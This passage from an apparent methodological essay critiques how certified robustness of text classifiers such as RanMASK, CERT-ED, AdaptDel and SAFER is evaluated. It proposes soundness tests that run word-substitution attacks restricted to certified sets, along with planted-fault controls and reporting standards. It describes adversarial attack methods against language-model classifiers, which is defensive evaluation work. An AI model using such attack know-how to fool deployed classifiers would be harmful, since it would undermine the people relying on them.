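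With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, CluCERT reports average radii of 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST2, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK with the same shortening step. Without the filter, CluCERT's radii were 3.38 and 1.51, so most of its reported gain over RanMASK comes from the other changes. None of these numbers counts as a certified radius until someone proves the missing steps.

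CluCERT also reports an average radius of 1.16 words on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The answers are numbers, so the program needs no judge. The certificate is supposed to cover any replacement word, including a different number in the question. If a problem asks for the price of three apples, a certificate for one changed word means that the answer should stay the same when "three" is changed to "five". If a model solves both problems correctly, the certificate is false.

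## What evaluation would test certified accuracy honestly?

Anyone with the model can check CluCERT's certificate for the apples problem without a special attack, by changing "three" to "five", running the vote on both questions and comparing the answers. Published evaluations of text certificates seldom include such a direct test. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, run TextFooler or a similar attack without considering the certified radius, and present both results as evidence of robustness.

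Two separate tests would be better than one. A soundness test checks whether the certificates are true by attacking only certified texts, using only the substitutions that each certificate covers. Any confirmed label change beyond the few failures that alpha permits exposes a fault. A usefulness test measures how often the classifier is right when attacks are unrestricted. A classifier can do well or badly on this second test whether or not its certificates are true.

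### Is it redundant to attack a proved bound?

A proof covers every text in the threat set, including those that no attack would find, so on this view there is no point in running an attack inside that set.

That is true of the theorem. It is also true of erase-and-check with a deterministic filter, because the program tries every erased version itself.

For a sampled certificate, the view is right if someone has checked the proof and its conditions for the synonym table in use, the program computes the bound that the proof requires, and the claim covers only the smoothed classifier and the stated threat set. The problems with RanMASK's averaging shortcut and CluCERT's filter can be found without running the code, and an attack might have missed both. But a soundness test mainly checks whether the program splits words, shortens texts and counts votes as the proof assumes, which can't be learned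 from reading the proof.

The standard advice on attacks comes from work on defences without proofs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues told researchers to check that an attack succeeds more often as the permitted change grows. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that each defence needs an attack designed for it. Both recommendations apply here, but a tester can also try to refute the exact claim in a certificate.

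### Checks to run before any attack

The easiest check is to run the certification program on a base classifier that returns the same label for every input. The vote is always unanimous, so the program should return the largest radius the method allows. For RanMASK on a 38-word news item with four words kept, that radius is five words. A program with the counting error in RanMASK's printed procedure would return six. No attack could reveal the error on this classifier, because its label never changes.

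The right answer for CERT-ED with 90% of the words deleted and 4,000 copies is six edits. Huang and colleagues published their code, so anyone can run this check.

A tester can also check SAFER quickly by replacing a word with a synonym from the same small group. The original and changed texts have the same possible copies, so the program should produce identical copies of both if the seed and the order of words in the lists stay the same. If it doesn't, something outside the theorem, such as the step that shortens long reviews, is changing the copies.

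### Trying every substitution

On short texts, a tester can often replace the attack with a complete search. For example, a 12-word sentence in which five words have three synonyms each has 4^5, or 1,024, variants. If the smoothed classifier keeps three words in each masked copy, these variants produce only 2,215 different copies in total. Classifying each copy once gives every variant's vote share without sampling error. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured for RanMASK on news items, about 1,260 copies a second, this takes less than two seconds.

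RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement word, though, so a search through a synonym table tests only some of the substitutions it covers. A complete test of a one-word certificate has to try each of perhaps 50,000 words in each of the 12 positions. Each substitution affects 55 copies, so the test needs 33 million calls to the base classifier, or about seven hours on one processor. That is slow but feasible for a few dozen sentences.

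SAFER has too many copies to list when the words come from large groups. The tester can still try all 1,024 variants, with 10,000 random copies of each, in a little over two hours. The variants with the smallest leads then need a second vote.

For longer texts, the tester should use an attack that searches for the smallest lead in the vote, as described earlier, and strictly limit it to the certified set. Most of these texts should be chosen at random from those with certificates, because only a random sample can show how common violations are. A separate group of texts that barely qualified for certificates is a better place to look for a first violation.

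### Confirming a violation

An altered text found by the search is only a candidate until a vote on new copies confirms that it changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Suppose there are two labels and the correct label's true share of the vote on the altered text is 0.45. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a test on about 1,900 new copies has a 90% chance of showing that the share is below one half. If the true share is 0.49, the same chance requires about 48,000 copies. Testing 50 candidates at that false-alarm rate gives at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.

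The results in *AdaptDel* show how much the accuracy of a vote over 100 copies can vary without any attack. Huang and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on 200 film reviews before each of five attacks. A classifier without smoothing scored 94.0% all five times, which suggests that the reviews were the same, but AdaptDel's accuracy ranged from 86.0% to 89.0%.

After confirming a violation, the tester should run a much larger vote on the original text. If the correct label's share in that vote is lower than the bound the program used, an unlucky sample may have produced the false certificate. If the share is as high as the program assumed and the label still flips, the proof or the calculation is wrong.

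Counting violations is a weaker way to separate bad luck from a fault. Suppose 300 of 400 texts receive certificates. With an alpha of 0.001, bad luck would produce at most 0.4 false certificates on average, and three or more would occur less than 1% of the time. With an alpha of 0.05, the average could be as high as 20, and it would take about 30 confirmed violations to rule out bad luck with similar confidence. The calculation uses all 400 texts because any of them could have received a false certificate. A soundness test should therefore use a small alpha, even if the published certificates used a larger one.

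### A fault planted on purpose

A search may find no faults because it is a bad search. The tester can check this by planting a fault and seeing whether the same procedure detects it.

One way is to rig the base classifier and inflate the certified radius. For RanMASK, the tester picks an unusual word and makes the base classifier return a fixed wrong label whenever that word is visible. The tester then takes 38-word news items that have valid certificates for five changed words, with four words left visible in each masked copy, and raises their radius to six. If an attacker puts the unusual word in any six positions, it is visible in 51.3% of the masked copies, so the wrong label wins and every inflated certificate is false. With five positions, the word is visible in 44.6% of the copies, and the correct label still wins.

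The tester then runs the attack without revealing the word, though the word must be among the candidates. The attack should find violations at six changes and none at five. A violation at five would point to an error in the test. Passing this control is a minimum requirement, because the fault the word causes is easy to find: each use changes the prediction on about a tenth of the copies.

A harder control uses sentences short enough to search completely. The tester leaves the base classifier unchanged, inflates the certified radius by one or two words, and uses the complete search to list every certificate that is now false. There may be none at first, because certified radii are often far smaller than the number of changes a real attack needs, and the tester then has to increase the radius further. Once there are false certificates, the tester runs the ordinary attack on the same sentences.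 If the attack finds 34 of 40 false certificates, its detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 94%.

The attack by Delattre and colleagues fell short of the decision threshold even beyond the certified budget, and it never passed a control of this kind. When an attack fails such a control, it makes sense to improve the attack before reporting anything about the certificates.

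### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose the attack passes its controls, and the tester runs it on 300 randomly chosen certified texts and confirms no violations. If the attack could find violations in 1% of certified texts, a random sample of 300 would include none of those texts only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack can find violations in less than about 1% of certified texts. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 texts, again with no confirmed violations.

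This limit doesn't cover violations that the attack cannot find. The second control helps a little. If the attack finds 85% of the violations on short sentences and the same rate held for long texts, the limit for all violations would be about 1.2%, or 1.4% at the lower end of the interval, 70%. But violations on long texts may be much harder to find, and no complete search can check whether they are. If the attack found only one in ten, the limit would be 10%.

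By the same arithmetic, a tester with a perfect attack needs about 150 texts to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that makes 2% of certificates false. If the attack finds only half of the violations, the tester needs about 300.

### Letting the attacker do anything

The usefulness test needs a range of attacks, because a single attack can favor the wrong classifier. *AdaptDel* includes results for FreeLB, an adversarially trained classifier without smoothing. On film reviews, FreeLB kept 73.5% accuracy under Clare, compared with 66.5% for AdaptDel. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB fell to 6.0%, while AdaptDel kept 57.5%.

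Real attackers can try several methods on the same text, so the test should count a text as surviving only if it survives every attack. By that measure, FreeLB's accuracy is at most 6.0%.

Time limits matter just as much. Huang and colleagues attacked CERT-ED and RanMASK on film reviews in two papers, allowing each attack ten minutes per review in *CERT-ED* and two hours in *AdaptDel*.

| Attack | CERT-ED, ten minutes | CERT-ED, two hours | RanMASK, ten minutes | RanMASK, two hours |
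|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | 82.3% | 67.5% | 85.5% | 68.0% |
| BAE-I | 71.1% | 69.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| TextFooler | 54.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 43.0% |

With a ten-minute limit, RanMASK appeared to be almost 11 points better than CERT-ED under BAE-I, but with a two-hour limit that lead disappeared. RanMASK is slower than CERT-ED, and most of the BAE-I attacks on it had timed out in the first paper. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second paper used 200 reviews instead of 1,000 and limited every attack to 3,000 queries. But the query limit should have made the attacks weaker, and the drop of about 15 points or more under Clare is too large to be chance.

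For an honest evaluation, unfinished attacks should be reported separately. When Clare was used to attack CERT-ED on satirical articles, 6.8% of the articles were already misclassified, no predictions were flipped, and the attacks on the other 93.2% did not finish. If Clare had unlimited time, CERT-ED's accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 0% to 93.2%.

Besides separating timeouts, researchers should separate attacks that reach their query limit from those that tried everything and found nothing. Both papers count both kinds as failures. *AdaptDel* also doesn't make clear whether a query is one vote over 100 copies or one call to the base classifier. Its limit of 3,000 queries would allow 300,000 calls under the first definition, but only 3,000 calls, enough for 30 votes, under the second. Researchers should give the limit in base-classifier calls.

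Annotators should also read a sample of the altered texts that fool the classifier. Zeng and colleagues do not count an altered text as adversarial if annotators give it a different label from the original or can't decide. If an attack flips 300 of 1,000 texts and annotators reject a fifth of those, attacked accuracy rises by six percentage points.

Finally, the comparison should include the control suggested earlier, a classifier with the same noisy training but no vote.

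### When the two accuracies bracket the truth

Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy are lower and upper bounds on accuracy against the worst permitted text only if both are measured for the same classifier and the same set of permitted substitutions. Published pairs of figures rarely meet this condition.

With 90% of the words deleted, CERT-ED has a median certified radius of three edits on AG News, and its accuracy under TextFooler is 56.1%. The median radius implies that accuracy against three edits is at least roughly 50%. It could be far above 56%, because TextFooler had no limit on the number of words it could change, and most of its successes may have needed more than three changes.

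Researchers could get a valid upper limit for three edits from the attack logs, without running new attacks. They would count only the successes that changed three words or fewer and take the remaining accuracy as the limit. It would be loose, because TextFooler doesn't minimize the number of changes. An attack restricted to three edits would give a tighter limit.

The evaluation should also certify and attack the same classifier. The certificates in *CERT-ED* apply to the smoothed classifier, while the attacks targeted a 100-copy vote. Some of that vote's errors are due to chance, so attacked accuracy can fall below certified accuracy even if every certificate is true. Taking a new, larger vote on each text where the attack succeeded would correct for this. To measure the accuracy of the deployed product, evaluators should attack it with the number of copies it will use and report that result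 separately.

### Numbers that flatter a certificate

Huang and colleagues write in *AdaptDel* that no single number can summarize certified accuracy without losing critical information, and they plot certified accuracy against the radius. Their tables and headlines, like those of most papers in this area, still rely on single numbers, several of which are easy to misread.

The median radius can reflect the settings more than the classifier. On spam e-mails with 90% of the words removed, CERT-ED and RanMASK both have a median radius of six, which is the most either method can certify at that setting, even with a unanimous vote. Both methods reach that maximum on at least half of the e-mails, so the tie doesn't show that they are equally robust.

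Counting the texts that a certificate covers makes modest gains look enormous. *AdaptDel* reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude. On the spam data, the median certificate grew from about 10^39 texts for CERT-ED to about 10^73 for AdaptDel+, the version with tuned deletion rates. In *CERT-ED*'s results on the same e-mails, four extra edits add about 28 orders of magnitude, so the gain from AdaptDel+ amounts to about five more edits. That is a real improvement, but it is much easier to judge in edits. The count also assumes a vocabulary of 50,265 items, the number of word pieces in RoBERTa's vocabulary, whereas the attacker in these papers edits whole words separated by spaces, and the number of possible words is not fixed.

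Enlarging certificates can also reduce accuracy. On unaltered texts from LUN, a dataset of unreliable news, AdaptDel+ scored 95.1%, compared with 98.2% for CERT-ED, so its error rate was almost three times as high. *AdaptDel*, however, reports in its summary that the loss on unaltered texts is no more than two points.

An average over certified texts leaves out those without a certificate. When Delattre and colleagues raised the rate at which the program replaces added tokens from 10% to 100%, the average certified number of tokens rose from 2.29 to 8.00, but the share of examples with a certificate fell from 82% to 41%. The averages appear to include only the certified examples. All the percentages in that comparison are multiples of 1/17, which suggests a very small sample, perhaps 17 or 34 examples.

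Choosing the settings after seeing the results is another way to get a better score. The main table in *CERT-ED* shows one of three noise levels for each dataset, with scores from the test set. For AG News, it shows the 80% level, where CERT-ED's median certificate covers slightly more texts than RanMASK's. At 90%, RanMASK's covers about 10,000 times as many. The appendix gives the full results, and the paper acknowledges that AG News is the exception among its five datasets, but the main table alone doesn't show the reversal. *AdaptDel* handles this better for AdaptDel+ by tuning the deletion rates on training data.

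The most informative replacement for all these figures is certified accuracy at each radius from zero upwards, calculated over every test text. It should be reported alongside accuracy on unaltered texts and accuracy under attacks limited to the same radii. Even these results wouldn't show whether the certified changes preserve meaning. Huang and colleagues concede in *AdaptDel* that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning.

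### What a paper should report

A reader who wants to repeat or challenge a certified accuracy needs the following information:

- The exact synonym table as a file, not just its name, with the rule for splitting text into words.
- Every approximation between the theorem and the program.
- Alpha, and how the program divides it between bounds, texts and repeated attempts.
- The number of copies for certification, for normal use and under attack.
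- What the attacker sees, such as labels, vote shares, averaged probabilities or the whole model.
- Limits on time and on base-classifier calls.
- Separate counts for successful attacks, completed failures, timeouts and attacks that reached the query limit.
- The altered texts, with the result of a fresh vote on each.

The table applies the main points to the four methods.

| | SAFER | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel |
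|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat set | Synonyms with a similarity of at least 0.8, for every word | Any replacement, for a limited number of words | A limited number of edits of any kind | Same as CERT-ED |
| Known problems with the bound | None, if the perturbation sets are equal in size and synonymy is symmetric | Vote share in place of β; printed procedure returns one word too many | None | Procedure in the main text returns one edit too many |
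| Alpha | 1%, given as an example | 5% per text | 5% per text | 5% per text, half for each of two bounds |
| Copies for the certificate | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Copies under attack | No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unfinished attacks | No attack | Not listed separately | Counted as robust | Counted as robust |
| Fresh vote on successful texts | No attack | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
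| Attack limited to the certified set | None | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The problem in the AdaptDel column is probably an error in the write-up. The paper's appendix gives a more general version of the procedure, which correctly tests the next radius and returns the last one that passed. The check with a constant classifier would show which version the program follows.

The last row is the most serious omission, and computing time doesn't explain it. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attacks in *CERT-ED* took 200 days of processor time, but none of those attacks tested the certificates. If the attacker reuses the random draws, a search for four changed words in a 38-word item takes about 80,000 calls to the base classifier, or about a minute at RanMASK's speed. A soundness test on 300 news items, including a fresh vote of 48,000 copies on the most damaging text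 found for each, would take less than ten hours.
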